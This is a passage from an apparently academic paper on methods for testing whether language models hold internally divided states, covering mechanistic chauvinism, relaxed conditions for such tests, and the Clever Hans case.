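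The most serious objection is that models can have internal divisions that people do not. Millière and Rathkopf use "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model lacks real competence whenever it reaches an answer differently from us. They point to small networks trained on clock arithmetic. At one stage of training, such a network already contains a general method for solving the problems, but memorised answers still interfere with it. This internal division is real, and it has nothing to do with hemispheres or motives. Millière and Rathkopf suggest that research may begin by looking for human abilities in models and end with a different set of categories.

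These objections justify relaxing three of the conditions.

The match with people (condition 7) should apply only to claims about human-like organisation. Model B includes wine in prose but leaves it out of tables. This could be a real division between separate states, and a danger to users, even though no person is divided that way.

The second measure (condition 2) only has to respond in the model when the information is certainly there, and need not work for people. To compare the model with people, the researcher may need a different version of the task for each. Firestone gives a case in which people seemed to recognise images in a fundamentally different way from vision programs, because people's accuracy collapsed suddenly once a visible patch became too small. The programs showed the same sudden collapse when researchers used patches chosen for the programs. A researcher who can keep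 adjusting a task may go on until she gets the pattern she wants, so she should settle the task on one set of medicines and test it on another.

The researcher should state the circumstances in which she found the split and test new wordings within them (condition 3). The split does not have to appear in other circumstances. If it vanishes when the model writes reasoning text before its plan, it may still exist when the model plans without writing any, just as TJ could presumably have named the object in her hand if she had been able to see it.

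The other conditions should stay as they are, because they guard against errors that have nothing to do with human standards. In the 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by responding to cues that his owner gave unknowingly. The discovery of these cues defeated the claim that he could do arithmetic, whether or not a horse's arithmetic ought to resemble ours.
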